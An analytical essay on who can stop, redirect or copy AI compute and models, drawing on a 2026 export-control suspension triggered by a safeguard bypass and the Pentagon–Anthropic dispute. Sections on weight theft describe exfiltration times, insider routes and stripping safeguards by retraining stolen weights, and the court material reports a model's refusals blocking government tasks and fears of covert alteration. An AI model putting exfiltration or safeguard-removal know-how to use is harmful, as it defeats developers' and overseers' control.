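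The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The strength of this argument did not affect the speed of the veto, because Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening despite disagreeing with it.

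Access came back in stages:

- On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to go to what its letter called "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. Fable 5 remained off.
- On June 30 the department withdrew the licensing requirement for both models, which Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counted as the end of an 18-day standoff.
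- On July 1 Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft got it back soon afterward, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. It also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable new models and a substantial amount of compute for their research.

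Almost no compute was lost, because Anthropic's chips kept working and its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. To measure the harm to a customer, s must be the share of its work that needed the withdrawn model. A company that could switch to Opus 4.8 the same night had a replacement time near zero. If a company did 10% of its work with Fable 5 and could use no other model for it, it lost about 1.9 days of total output over the 19 days until July 1.

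This was step 3 on the Brown ladder, a shutdown by the developer, except that the government compelled it. It was fast because a single American company ran the model on servers it could control and was willing to obey. Such an order could not stop the imagined hacking system, because the developer has no control over it. The order would also do little against a model whose weights are already public. Kahn quoted Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who pointed out that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, such as encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed.

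If a government can write to a company and have its newest models suspended within seven hours, it has a strong veto over them. DeepLearning.AI called the Anthropic case the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model, so there is only one example, and another developer might have gone to court before complying. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the intervention an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A developer that could check nationality would not have to shut off everyone the next time.

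### Force

Iran needed no contract, court order or account on the machines to strike Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026. Force is the one kind of veto that works without anyone's cooperation. It also defeats most preparations for a power cut, since backup fuel can't keep a damaged building running. The holdout time is close to zero, and the attacker gains no computing capacity from the chips it destroys.

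The loss depends mostly on what the user has elsewhere. If a missile destroyed a building that held 5% of a company's compute, and the company needed ten days to rent the same amount in another country, it would lose the equivalent of half a day of its total compute. A company with all its machines in that building, and no way to rent others, would have to wait for new ones. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that a data center in the United Arab Emirates takes about 22 months to go from approval to running chips, not counting any delay from the war. If the company had kept its only copy of a model in the building, replacement compute would not recover the model.

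An attack can also deter projects it does not damage. In the Carnegie model, the United Arab Emirates ranked as the most attractive of the ten countries for a new AI data center, alongside the United States, but it would fall to fourth if the war delayed its projects by 18 months.

### Which vetoes are real, and how soon

For a large rented site in the United States with a few days of backup power, the vetoes on a typical list sort roughly as follows. The timings are judgments based on the cases above, and an analyst should replace them with the site's real figures, such as its fuel supply and notice periods.

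| Who holds the veto | When it takes effect | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Within hours, and technically within seconds | A claim for breach of contract; the user's other sites |
| Government, by an order to a company that obeys | Within hours | Needs an existing legal power; can't recall public weights |
| An armed attacker | Within hours | Compute and copies in other places |
| Network carriers | Within hours, if every link fails | Several carriers; training can continue |
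| Utility | Within days, when the fuel runs out | Fuel deliveries, on-site generation, limits on lawful disconnection |
| Gas supplier, at an off-grid site | Within days | Diesel generators |
| Landlord | Within months | The notice period, if the user starts looking early |
| Lessor or lender | Probably within months | The need for a court order |
| Permit authorities | Within months for a planned site | Much weaker once the site is running |
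| Chip vendor | Months to years | Installed chips keep working |
| Government, by an emergency power cut | Only on paper | No fast lawful procedure; backup power |

Some entries could change. Congress could create a procedure for emergency disconnection, and the last row would then depend on how well that procedure dealt with generators. Colgan and colleagues found that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and give little detail on how to carry out the decision.

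Other vetoes exist only on paper because nobody uses them, like the air-quality regulator's authority over the Memphis turbines while they ran without permits. A veto can also go unnoticed until someone uses it. Before June 12, few of Anthropic's customers would have listed the Commerce Department among the parties that could take a model away from them the same day.

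## Find who can redirect compute or copy what runs on it

The Commerce Department stopped Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with one letter. To run the models, it would have needed accounts on the machines, people to operate those machines, a steady supply of power and parts, and the weights in a form that chips can use. An analyst assessing who has commandeering power should therefore look for a party that has all of these or can make someone who has them cooperate.

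### What commandeering needs that halting does not

Administrator access lets someone start and end jobs, install software and decide who else may log in. Someone who controls the building but lacks this access can still wipe the machines and reinstall everything. The chips will work, but any model loaded on the machines will be erased.

A large cluster also needs skilled staff. If one chip in 200 failed each month, the rate assumed earlier for a supply cut, Colossus 1 would lose about 1,100 of its 220,000 chips a month. Staff would have to find each fault, move the work around it and fit a replacement. The people with these skills usually work for the operator or the tenant, and they could refuse, resign or do the job badly. A party that takes over a cluster therefore depends every day on other people's work and on the same suppliers as the previous user, whereas a utility engineer can stop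 a site by opening a breaker once.

To run the tenant's model, the holder needs complete, readable weights. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so software splits the weights across many, and someone who obtains only some of the pieces can't run the model. The holder also needs the program that tells the chips how to use the weights, though this is normally stored on the same machines.

Whether taking over a site brings the model along depends mostly on the state of the site at that moment. The new holder gets only the chips if:

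- the tenant has already left and deleted its files,
- the weights on site are encrypted and only the tenant has the key, or
- the holder has to wipe the machines to get in.

The holder can get the model too if:

- it has administrator access while the model is loaded and readable,
- it finds an unencrypted copy in storage,
- it has the tenant's passwords or encryption keys, or
- it can make the tenant's own staff help.

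The most useful things to find out are where a readable copy of the weights exists and who holds the keys to the encrypted copies. The answers can change within minutes. Before a new holder has learned how the system works, a tenant that can delete its keys remotely could leave them with the chips but no usable model.

### The operator's technical control

The operator already has the accounts, the staff and the supply contracts. To redirect the hardware, it stops accepting the tenant's jobs, ends those already running, closes the tenant's accounts, clears the machines and loads its own software. An operator takes much the same steps whenever one customer leaves and another arrives.

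Tenants can encrypt a model's weights in storage and on their way across a network. But the chips have to do arithmetic on the unencrypted weights, so these are ordinarily readable in the machines' memory while the model runs. In many cloud services, the tenant's software runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the operator's software creates and controls. The operator can usually read the virtual machine's memory and so copy the weights. If the tenant rents whole machines and installs its own operating system, the operator has less access through software but still has physical access to the hardware.

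The operator might also direct the running model without copying it. If the model answers any request from inside the cluster, someone with access to the internal network could send requests that bypass the developer's checks on customer requests. The developer can prevent this by having the model's software authenticate every request, including those from inside the cluster.

Some processors can narrow this access by keeping data encrypted in memory and decrypting it only inside the chip, a method called confidential computing. It works in steps:

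1. The chip produces a signed report of the software it is running.
2. A server that the tenant controls, somewhere else, checks the report.
3. The server releases the key to the weights only if the software is the version that the tenant approved.

If an operator altered the software to read the weights, the report would change and the tenant's server would withhold the key.

Encryption protects the tenant's numbers, but the operator can still switch the machines off, or remove the tenant and run its own work. The operator also has physical access to the machines, and researchers have extracted secrets from protected processors by attaching equipment to them. The tenant has to trust the chip maker, whose keys make the signed report believable. Encryption also doesn't stop someone who logs in with the developer's own credentials. In the table for Colossus 1, a well-built system of this kind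 would move SpaceX's answer on copying close to "no" and leave its answers on stopping and redirecting unchanged.

When a developer also operates the hardware, encryption can't protect its model from the operator. Google trains its own models and runs them on chips it owns, so it can redirect the hardware, direct the running model and copy the weights without asking any other company. Outsiders can still stop parts of its work.

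### Rights that come from a contract

A company can also gain commandeering power over a model it did not make by agreement. Under the terms in OpenAI's April 2026 *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP*, Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032. The license is now non-exclusive, so OpenAI may license the same technology to others. OpenAI may also serve its products through any cloud provider, but they will still ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need.

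OpenAI granted the license willingly, but it still counts as a power that Microsoft holds alone, because Microsoft needs no new agreement to use it until 2032. Microsoft also has chips, data centers and the staff to run them. A developer that rented from Microsoft without granting such a license would risk losing only the machines.

The detailed terms of a license decide how much power it gives. An analyst should look for answers to these questions:

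- Does the licensee hold the weights, or only a right to send requests to a model that the developer runs?
- Does the license cover models that the developer has not made yet?
- May the licensee retrain the model or remove its safeguards?
- Must the licensee delete its copies when the license ends, and could anyone check that it had?

A licensee that holds the weights can keep running the model during a dispute, and the developer would have to go to court to stop it, whereas one that only sends requests loses the model as soon as the developer switches it off. Microsoft lost Claude Fable 5 this way in June 2026. Its contracts therefore put it in a much stronger position with OpenAI's models than with Anthropic's, even though it offered both to customers.

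Contracts can also give someone a right to the chips without a right to the tenant's model weights. SpaceX's stated right to reallocate capacity at Colossus 1 is an example. A lender that accepted chips as loan collateral may have a similar right to take them and sell or rent them out if the borrower stops paying.

These licensing questions hardly matter for a model whose weights are public, since anyone with enough chips can run it.

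### Theft, and why copying needs separate treatment

A thief can copy what runs on the compute without any right to do so. The thief might be an employee with legitimate access, an outsider with an employee's stolen password, a member of the operator's staff or a foreign intelligence service. The thief needs access to a complete, readable copy, if only for a moment, and a way to get it out.

Size gives the developer some protection. At one byte per weight, a model as large as Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. The time needed to send that much data out of a building depends on the speed of the connection:

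| Outbound speed available to the thief | Time to send 2.8 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 37 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 6 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 26 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 8.5 months |

A developer can therefore make theft over the network much slower by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. This works best when legitimate traffic is small compared with the weights. A 500-word answer takes about 3 kilobytes, so a million of them take about 3 gigabytes, roughly a thousandth of the size of the weights, and a theft would stand out. A service that sent a billion such answers a day would send about 3 terabytes, and the weights could leave in a similar volume of traffic. Speed limits also don't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a portable drive.

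Outsiders cannot easily judge how well developers can prevent theft. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) recommended working with leading developers to protect their innovations from hackers and insiders. It also called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, stating that those running AI on the government's most sensitive data must be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". This implies that officials did not think the existing standards were good enough in July 2025. It is weaker evidence about any particular developer, whose security could be better or worse than the standards require.

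That nobody has announced the theft of a leading model is also weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since the owner might not know.

Copying differs from the other powers because a theft at one site gives away the whole model, whereas a power cut at one of ten sites would remove only about a tenth of the developer's compute for a while. Suppose a developer keeps its weights at ten sites, each with a 2% chance of a successful theft in a given year. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If the sites all share the same weaknesses, the probability falls toward 2%, because a thief would usually succeed at all of them or at none.

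Keeping copies in several places lets a developer carry on elsewhere if a missile hits one site, a landlord turns hostile or a substation fails, but each place with a readable copy is another place to steal it from. The developer can ease this trade-off by storing encrypted backups widely and keeping the keys at only a few sites.

If the owner discovers the theft, it can shut down the site, change its passwords and repair the weakness, and a court might order the thief to delete the files, but the owner could never be sure that no other copy remained. The thief could also remove the model's safeguards by training it further, which takes far less compute than training a model from the start. Someone who has the weights can do this without the developer's help and without sending requests that the developer might notice.

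Running a stolen copy of a model still takes chips, and the number depends on what the thief wants to do. Two ordinary AI servers, with a total of 16 chips that have 192 gigabytes of memory each, would barely hold a model the size of Kimi K3, and answering requests would take somewhat more memory. A few servers fit in an office, use its electricity and attract no attention. The utility, landlord and chip supplier could each stop the thief in principle, but only if they knew what the servers were doing.

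Serving a stolen model to millions of people, or using it to train a successor, takes a large cluster. A thief who tried either would depend on as many other parties as the original developer does, and any of them might refuse. Their vetoes are therefore a fairly good check on mass use of a stolen model but a poor check on its use by a small group. A small group might be enough for some of the most worrying purposes, such as breaking into computer systems.

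A stolen copy of a model also lacks the developer's later improvements, so it loses much of its commercial value when the developer releases something better. But it can still do everything it could do when it was stolen.

### Legal compulsion under the Defense Production Act

A government can get commandeering power by ordering a company that already has it to act on the government's behalf. The company's staff then do the work, so the government needs no administrators of its own. It does need a law that covers the demand, and laws that let a government stop something often don't let it compel a company to supply it.

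In the United States, the main legal power that might be used to redirect compute is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) analyzed how far the act reaches into AI, after the Pentagon threatened to use it to override Anthropic's limits on military use. The Biden administration had earlier used only the act's information-gathering powers on AI, in a since-rescinded order that made developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. The powers to compel supply are in Title I of the act.

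**Priority orders.** The president can require a company to perform a national defense contract before its other contracts. The government uses this power regularly, including for software and computing services. If it used the power on an AI model, the company would have to handle the government's requests first, but the government would get the same product as everyone else. Rozenshtein regards this authority as well established.

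The same power seems to fit rented chips even better. Companies such as CoreWeave and SpaceX already sell computing capacity, so a priority order would require them to deliver their ordinary product sooner. If the government placed such an order with SpaceX for half of Colossus 1, SpaceX would have to fill it before supplying Anthropic. The act protects companies from claims for damages that result from obeying an order, so Anthropic would have little chance of recovering its losses from SpaceX. Without the threat of such claims, an operator loses its main reason not to break its contract.

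**Compelled contracts and allocation.** Title I also lets the president require a capable company to accept a contract it doesn't want, and to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers necessary for national defense. Unlike a priority order, allocation lets the government decide how a product is distributed among everyone, without being the customer. The government used this power during the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. As worded, the power could also be used to move computing capacity from one AI developer to another. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. There is therefore little case law on what it allows.

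The president also has to find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The leading AI chips could plausibly meet that test when developers are competing for every large cluster. A model fits the test less well because using its weights doesn't use them up, though the computing capacity to run it can be scarce.

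### Why new terms are easier to compel than a new model

A government demand is much stronger if the company already makes the product. Some federal agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, hold that the act lets them order products a company doesn't ordinarily make. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. Recent Supreme Court decisions support Baker's reading, since the court has been reluctant to find sweeping powers in ambiguous laws. The Commerce Department's regulations also partly support it, because they let a company reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform, unless the department directs otherwise.

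If the government demanded an existing model without the developer's limits on its use, it would argue that this is the same product, with the same weights and capabilities, on different contract terms. The developer would answer that the limits are part of the service and that it sells nobody a version without them. It could add that the regulations let a company turn down a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, though that exception, too, applies only until the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The government could also turn to the allocation power, which lets the president set conditions. Rozenshtein considered the question open but thought the breadth of the allocation wording arguably favored the government.

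An order to retrain the model so that it no longer refuses certain tasks is much harder to defend, because the result looks like a new product. The government would have one textual argument, that the Defense Production Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of the cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order it. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that fills gaps in court procedure. The Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel, so the government would start from a stronger position. It would also face a free speech argument that courts haven't settled. If choosing how to train a model is a form of expression, forcing a developer to train it differently might violate the First Amendment.

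The table below sorts possible demands by this reasoning. Rozenshtein discussed access to a model, the terms of access and retraining. The entries for chips and a copy of the weights extend the same test.

| Demand on the company | Does it already sell this? | The government's legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Rent us your chips before other customers | Yes, if it is a cloud company | Strong |
| Give us access to your model before other customers | Yes | Strong |
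| Give us the model without your limits on its use | Disputed | Uncertain, perhaps slightly favorable |
| Give us a copy of the weights | Usually not, if it sells only access | Untested and probably weaker |
| Retrain the model to our specification | Probably not | Weakest |

The demand for the weights deserves more attention than it gets. A developer that sells only access could object that its weights are an item it doesn't supply. If the government obtained them over that objection, it would no longer need to compel any retraining, because its own staff or a contractor could retrain the copy. The developer would have no practical way to prevent this.

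A company that refused an order would face criminal penalties. Rozenshtein expected a company that objected to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which a court can sometimes do within days. Meanwhile, the government could use the chips or the model. A priority order might give it a few days of computing, which it could give back. If the order was for the weights, a few days would be enough to copy them, and a later ruling could do little about it.

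The act could also help a government keep the inputs coming, which is the problem that defeats most commandeering. Title I isn't limited to AI companies, so the government could place priority orders with a data center's parts and maintenance suppliers as well as its operator. A supplier who disapproved would then need a legal ground for refusing. No private party on the list for Colossus 1 has comparable power over the others.

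### Whether the act is still in force

Most of the act's powers, including Title I, expire unless Congress renews them. When Rozenshtein wrote, they were due to expire on September 30, 2026. A stopgap spending law, whose text is in the Congressional Record (2026) for September 1, moved that date to December 11, 2026. The president signed the law the next day, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The powers were therefore still in force in early December 2026, days before they were due to expire.

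The government's funding runs out on the same date. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on November 30 that Congress had not agreed on new funding and that another temporary extension, probably into February or March, was most likely. Funding and the act's end date are set separately, so a new spending law would have to extend the act explicitly, as the September law did. A lapse seems unlikely to last, given how often Congress has renewed the act and how much the administration uses it. In October the administration turned to the act's funding powers to raise fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*). An analyst should still check the date, because an order that is lawful on December 10 might have no legal basis on December 12.

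A longer renewal could come with tighter limits. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to September 2031 but allow the president to use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The committee responsible approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April. As of mid-August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House bill would add a step before the government could compel the supply of compute, but the step might not be a large one, since the president would be the one declaring the national emergency.

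### Priority access for the military

Governments can avoid many of these legal questions by getting companies to agree in advance. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Defense Department make agreements with cloud providers and other operators of computing infrastructure to "codify priority access to computing resources" in a national emergency. The stated purpose was to prepare the department for a significant conflict.

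Such an agreement would change the military's entry in a table like the one for Colossus 1 as soon as the operator signed it. The operator would already have consented, so the department wouldn't need to show that chips were scarce or rely on an allocation power that courts have hardly examined. The agreement would give the military power over the operator's hardware, but not over a tenant's model unless the tenant had given the operator the right to promise it.

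The Pentagon has since made agreements with many of the companies concerned, though the known ones are about using their AI. On May 1, 2026 it announced deals with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI to expand its use of AI on classified networks. It had already reached deals with xAI, OpenAI and Google. The companies agreed to allow "any lawful use" of their technology, according to *Pentagon makes deals with AI companies to expand classified work*, a New York Times story carried by the Miami Herald. The story did not mention emergency priority, and the details of the newest deals are secret.

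The story did draw much the same line between the chips and the model, rating the deals with the cloud companies as less significant than those with OpenAI and Google because the cloud companies only host the models. How the Pentagon may use a model depends on its agreement with the developer. People briefed on the talks said at least some of the companies had obtained safeguards on drones and surveillance, so "any lawful use" may give the Pentagon less freedom than the phrase suggests.

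A Pentagon official said that the deals would also keep the military from depending on any one company. If one developer withdrew, the military could fairly quickly replace its model with another already available on its networks, so the withdrawal would do less harm. There is no public information on whether any of these companies has also promised the military its machines in an emergency, so the entry for the Defense Department's contractual right to redirect a commercial data center should still be "not public".

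## Check whether one power can be turned into the other

A utility that can only cut a developer's electricity could still threaten to do so unless the developer runs a certain job. If the developer gave in, the utility would be directing the model through the developer's own staff, with no account on the cluster and no copy of the weights. A table that lists the utility as able only to stop the compute might therefore understate its power. An analyst should check whether each veto is strong enough to serve as a threat. The opposite check matters too, because someone who seizes the machines may not be able to keep them running if suppliers refuse to help.

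### When a threat to stop works

Suppose the holder of a veto makes a demand and threatens a halt if the target refuses. Let L be the target's loss from the halt, C the cost of doing what the holder asks, and p the chance that the holder would carry out the threat. Refusing costs the target p × L on average, and complying costs C, so the target complies when:

**p × L > C**

If L is 100 and C is 30, p must exceed 0.3. The threshold moves a great deal with the size of the demand and the size of the loss:

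| Loss from a halt (L) | Cost of complying (C) | Chance of a halt needed (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | Above 0.3 |
| 100 | 5 | Above 0.05 |
| 40 | 30 | Above 0.75 |
| 25 | 30 | No chance is high enough |

A veto that can extract a small concession may not be enough to extract a large one. If spare compute elsewhere reduced a target's loss in a halt from 100 to 40, the target would refuse a demand that made it lose 30 unless it thought refusing was more than 75% likely to bring a halt.

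Eight days without power would cost a 300-megawatt site about $160 million in revenue, as estimated earlier. A developer who bore that loss and saw an even chance of a halt would be better off accepting any demand that cost less than $80 million. Handing over the weights of a leading model would cost far more, so the utility couldn't get them by threatening to cut power.

The threat also has to be believable, which means the holder must gain more than it loses by carrying it out. Once the target has refused, a halt won't get the holder what it asked for, so the gain has to come from something else, such as a better-paying tenant or the effect on other targets who are watching. If the holder would lose 20 and gain 5 from a halt, a target who knew this would put p near zero, and even a threatened loss of 100 would give the holder little leverage. People sometimes carry out threats in anger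 or by mistake, so p is rarely exactly zero.

The target must also expect that complying will prevent the halt. If the chance of a halt after it complies is q, the condition becomes (p − q) × L > C. With L at 100, C at 30, p at 0.6 and q at 0.4, complying reduces the target's expected loss by only 20, which is less than C, so it refuses. A holder known for coming back with new demands is therefore less able to coerce the target.

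The kind of demand also matters. If the holder asks for a copy of a model, it can verify the copy by running it, and then it no longer needs the threat. If it asks the target to serve certain customers or refuse others, it has to keep checking that the target complies, and the threat has to stay believable for as long as the demand lasts.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to use a customer's veto, the power to stop buying, to change what Anthropic allowed its AI models to be used for. The department had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that fire without human involvement. According to Anthropic's *Brief of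 Petitioner* (2026), the department accepted these limits for more than a year, then began insisting on "all lawful uses" in September 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the later court opinion, dates a general instruction to put that kind of wording into AI contracts to January 2026.

On February 24, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to agree. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that the department threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to invoke the Defense Production Act and use the software anyway.

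Anthropic called the combination of threats paradoxical, since the supply-chain label would remove Claude from military systems, while using the Defense Production Act would be an attempt to commandeer it for them. Only the label was a veto used as a threat. The threat to commandeer Claude was less believable because it was uncertain how far the Act reached over a model's terms of use.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. Going by the threat condition, Anthropic either doubted that the department would act or valued the two limits more than what it expected to lose. The loss could have been well above the $200 million contract. The company later gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For a company that treats a limit as a matter of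 principle, C may be so high that no realistic L exceeds it.

The government then carried out the threat:

- On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and purported to bar military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.
- On March 4, Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply-chain risk.
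- On March 6, the department ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. It also canceled the $200 million arrangement.

If the holder has to carry out a threat, the threat has failed to get compliance. The department excluded a model whose "exquisite capabilities" Hegseth had praised at the February meeting, and it did not get the terms it wanted from Anthropic. It limited its loss by requiring Anthropic to keep providing services for up to six months. It also had other suppliers, and it has since announced agreements in which several of Anthropic's competitors accept "any lawful use". Those competitors had seen what refusal could lead to, though nothing public shows how much that influenced them.

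The government's lawyers acknowledged in a California court that none of these actions would have happened if Anthropic had accepted the term. Anthropic cited this as proof that a contract dispute, rather than a security danger, led to the designation. The acknowledgement also fits the pattern of a veto used to obtain compliance, because a concession would have averted the penalty.

### What each side feared the other could do

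The government said it was the one at risk of coercion. In a memorandum, Emil Michael, the department's chief negotiator, accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto" over the military. He warned that the company could disable Claude or secretly alter it in the middle of a war. At a hearing in March, government lawyer Eric Hamilton said the government worried that Anthropic would "manipulate the software" if it objected to an operation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). A vendor that could do this would have a formidable threat, because switching off a model during a battle might harm the military far more than most concessions the vendor could ask for.

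The company answered in an April 22 court filing that once Claude is running inside a secure government system, Anthropic's staff have no "back door or remote kill switch", cannot log in to change the model and cannot see how anyone uses it. The deployed model is static, and the government can test it thoroughly before using it. Cleared Anthropic engineers can reach it only if the department lets them. Anthropic had also offered contract language that disclaimed any veto over operations.

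Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, and Michael filed a declaration listing ways in which the company could affect its models both before and after delivery. If Anthropic was right, though, a threat to switch off the deployed copy was empty, because the company could not have carried it out. That left it with influence at other stages:

| Stage | What Anthropic can do, by its own account | What the Pentagon can do |
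|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | Train Claude to refuse certain tasks | Test the model and reject it |
| After deployment | Nothing without the department's permission | Use the model for whatever it will agree to do |
| The next version | Withhold it, or deliver it with different limits | Buy from another developer |

Anthropic said it could neither enforce its usage policy in military deployments nor see violations. The Pentagon therefore probably already had the technical ability to use Claude for some of the forbidden purposes, except where the model refused. It lacked the contractual right to do so, and it lacked confidence about what Claude would refuse.

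Anthropic feared that the government could force it to drop its limits on Claude, which would take away its say over uses it considered dangerous. It had argued that Claude was not safe for either of the forbidden purposes, because an error in an autonomous weapon could kill US service members or civilians, and because current surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do with large amounts of personal data.

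### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two different laws. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the wider measures, including the order to all federal agencies and the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. Her August ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), called the government's record "slim". Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

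The challenge to the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The law normally gives a company 30 days to respond before it is designated. Hegseth skipped this step by citing an urgent national security interest, so Anthropic had no time to prepare. On April 8 the court refused to suspend the designation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference with military procurement "during an active military conflict".

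At the hearing on May 19, Judge Karen Henderson said there was no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Judge Gregory Katsas raised a harder problem for Anthropic, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. He said that even without a real-time kill switch, the model was unpredictable, and the version the military would need in three months would be very different from the current one. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". This concern was about future supply, so it remained even though Anthropic had no access to the deployed copy.

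The D.C. Circuit ruled on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion, and Henderson dissented. Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation then under way had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

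None of these reasons depends on remote access, so winning the kill switch argument would not have been enough for Anthropic. The majority thought the vendor's influence came mainly from how it trained the model before delivery. The D.C. Circuit also rejected the free speech claim, holding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

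The two sides disagree most about what a supply-chain risk is. The law defines it as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or spy on its use. Anthropic read this as covering covert, hostile acts. Congress had in mind Kaspersky, a Russian software company, and the Chinese telecoms firms Huawei and ZTE. Anthropic argued that a real saboteur would have quietly signed the Pentagon's contract. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticized the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

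The argument about motive is strong as a reading of the statute but weaker as a description of the military's problem, because a model that refuses a task in combat does the same damage whether its developer was malicious or conscientious. But the department could have dealt with that by not buying Claude, as Anthropic's lawyers pointed out. The designation also kept contractors from using Claude on the department's work.

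On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the petition's claim that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

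While the September ruling stands, it gives the Pentagon more leverage over the next company that refuses a term. By Anthropic's account, the government had never publicly used this part of the law against a company. A supplier must now take seriously the chance of a lawful exclusion that also covers its sales through contractors, so both p and L have risen. A reversal would lower them again. The threat is still weak against a company that sells little to the military.

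### The European fear of an American "kill switch"

Governments can be targets too. The June 2026 directive, which led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone, made many Europeans worry that the US government could use American AI as a "kill switch". Adshead (2026), in *Data dive*, wrote on July 2 that the United States had shown it could use one, and that the EU and UK were responding with a wave of measures to build their own technology. If European businesses and public services depend on American models, the US government could threaten to withdraw them to win a dispute about something else.

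The best reply is that using the switch would be self-defeating. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, called the fears overblown. Reiners described the June shutoff as a hasty reaction to an alleged jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), in which officials used export controls because they had no other tool. A White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so with less harm to itself than by ordering some of its most profitable companies to stop serving customers. US officials had already accepted similar reasoning about China in 2025, when they relaxed controls on Nvidia chips to avoid handing the market to Huawei.

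In terms of the threat condition, Reiners argues that p is low because a halt would hurt the United States more than it helped. The June directive seems to be evidence against this, since the government did cut off foreign users, at some cost to an American company. But Washington had made no demand that Europe could have met to prevent the shutoff. An event like that raises the chance of a halt whether or not the target complies, so it raises both p and q and leaves the gap between them, which gives a threat its force, about the same. The directive removed any doubt that a shutoff could happen within hours, and it gives Europeans a good reason to want a backup, but it is much weaker evidence that Washington could use the threat of a shutoff to command them.

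Narrower threats would also be cheaper to carry out than the one Reiners considers. Washington could delay only the newest model, for one country or one ministry, and most of the revenue would keep coming in. A government facing even a 5% chance of losing 100 has reason to give up anything worth less than 5 to avoid it. A European government might therefore give way on small matters without an explicit threat.

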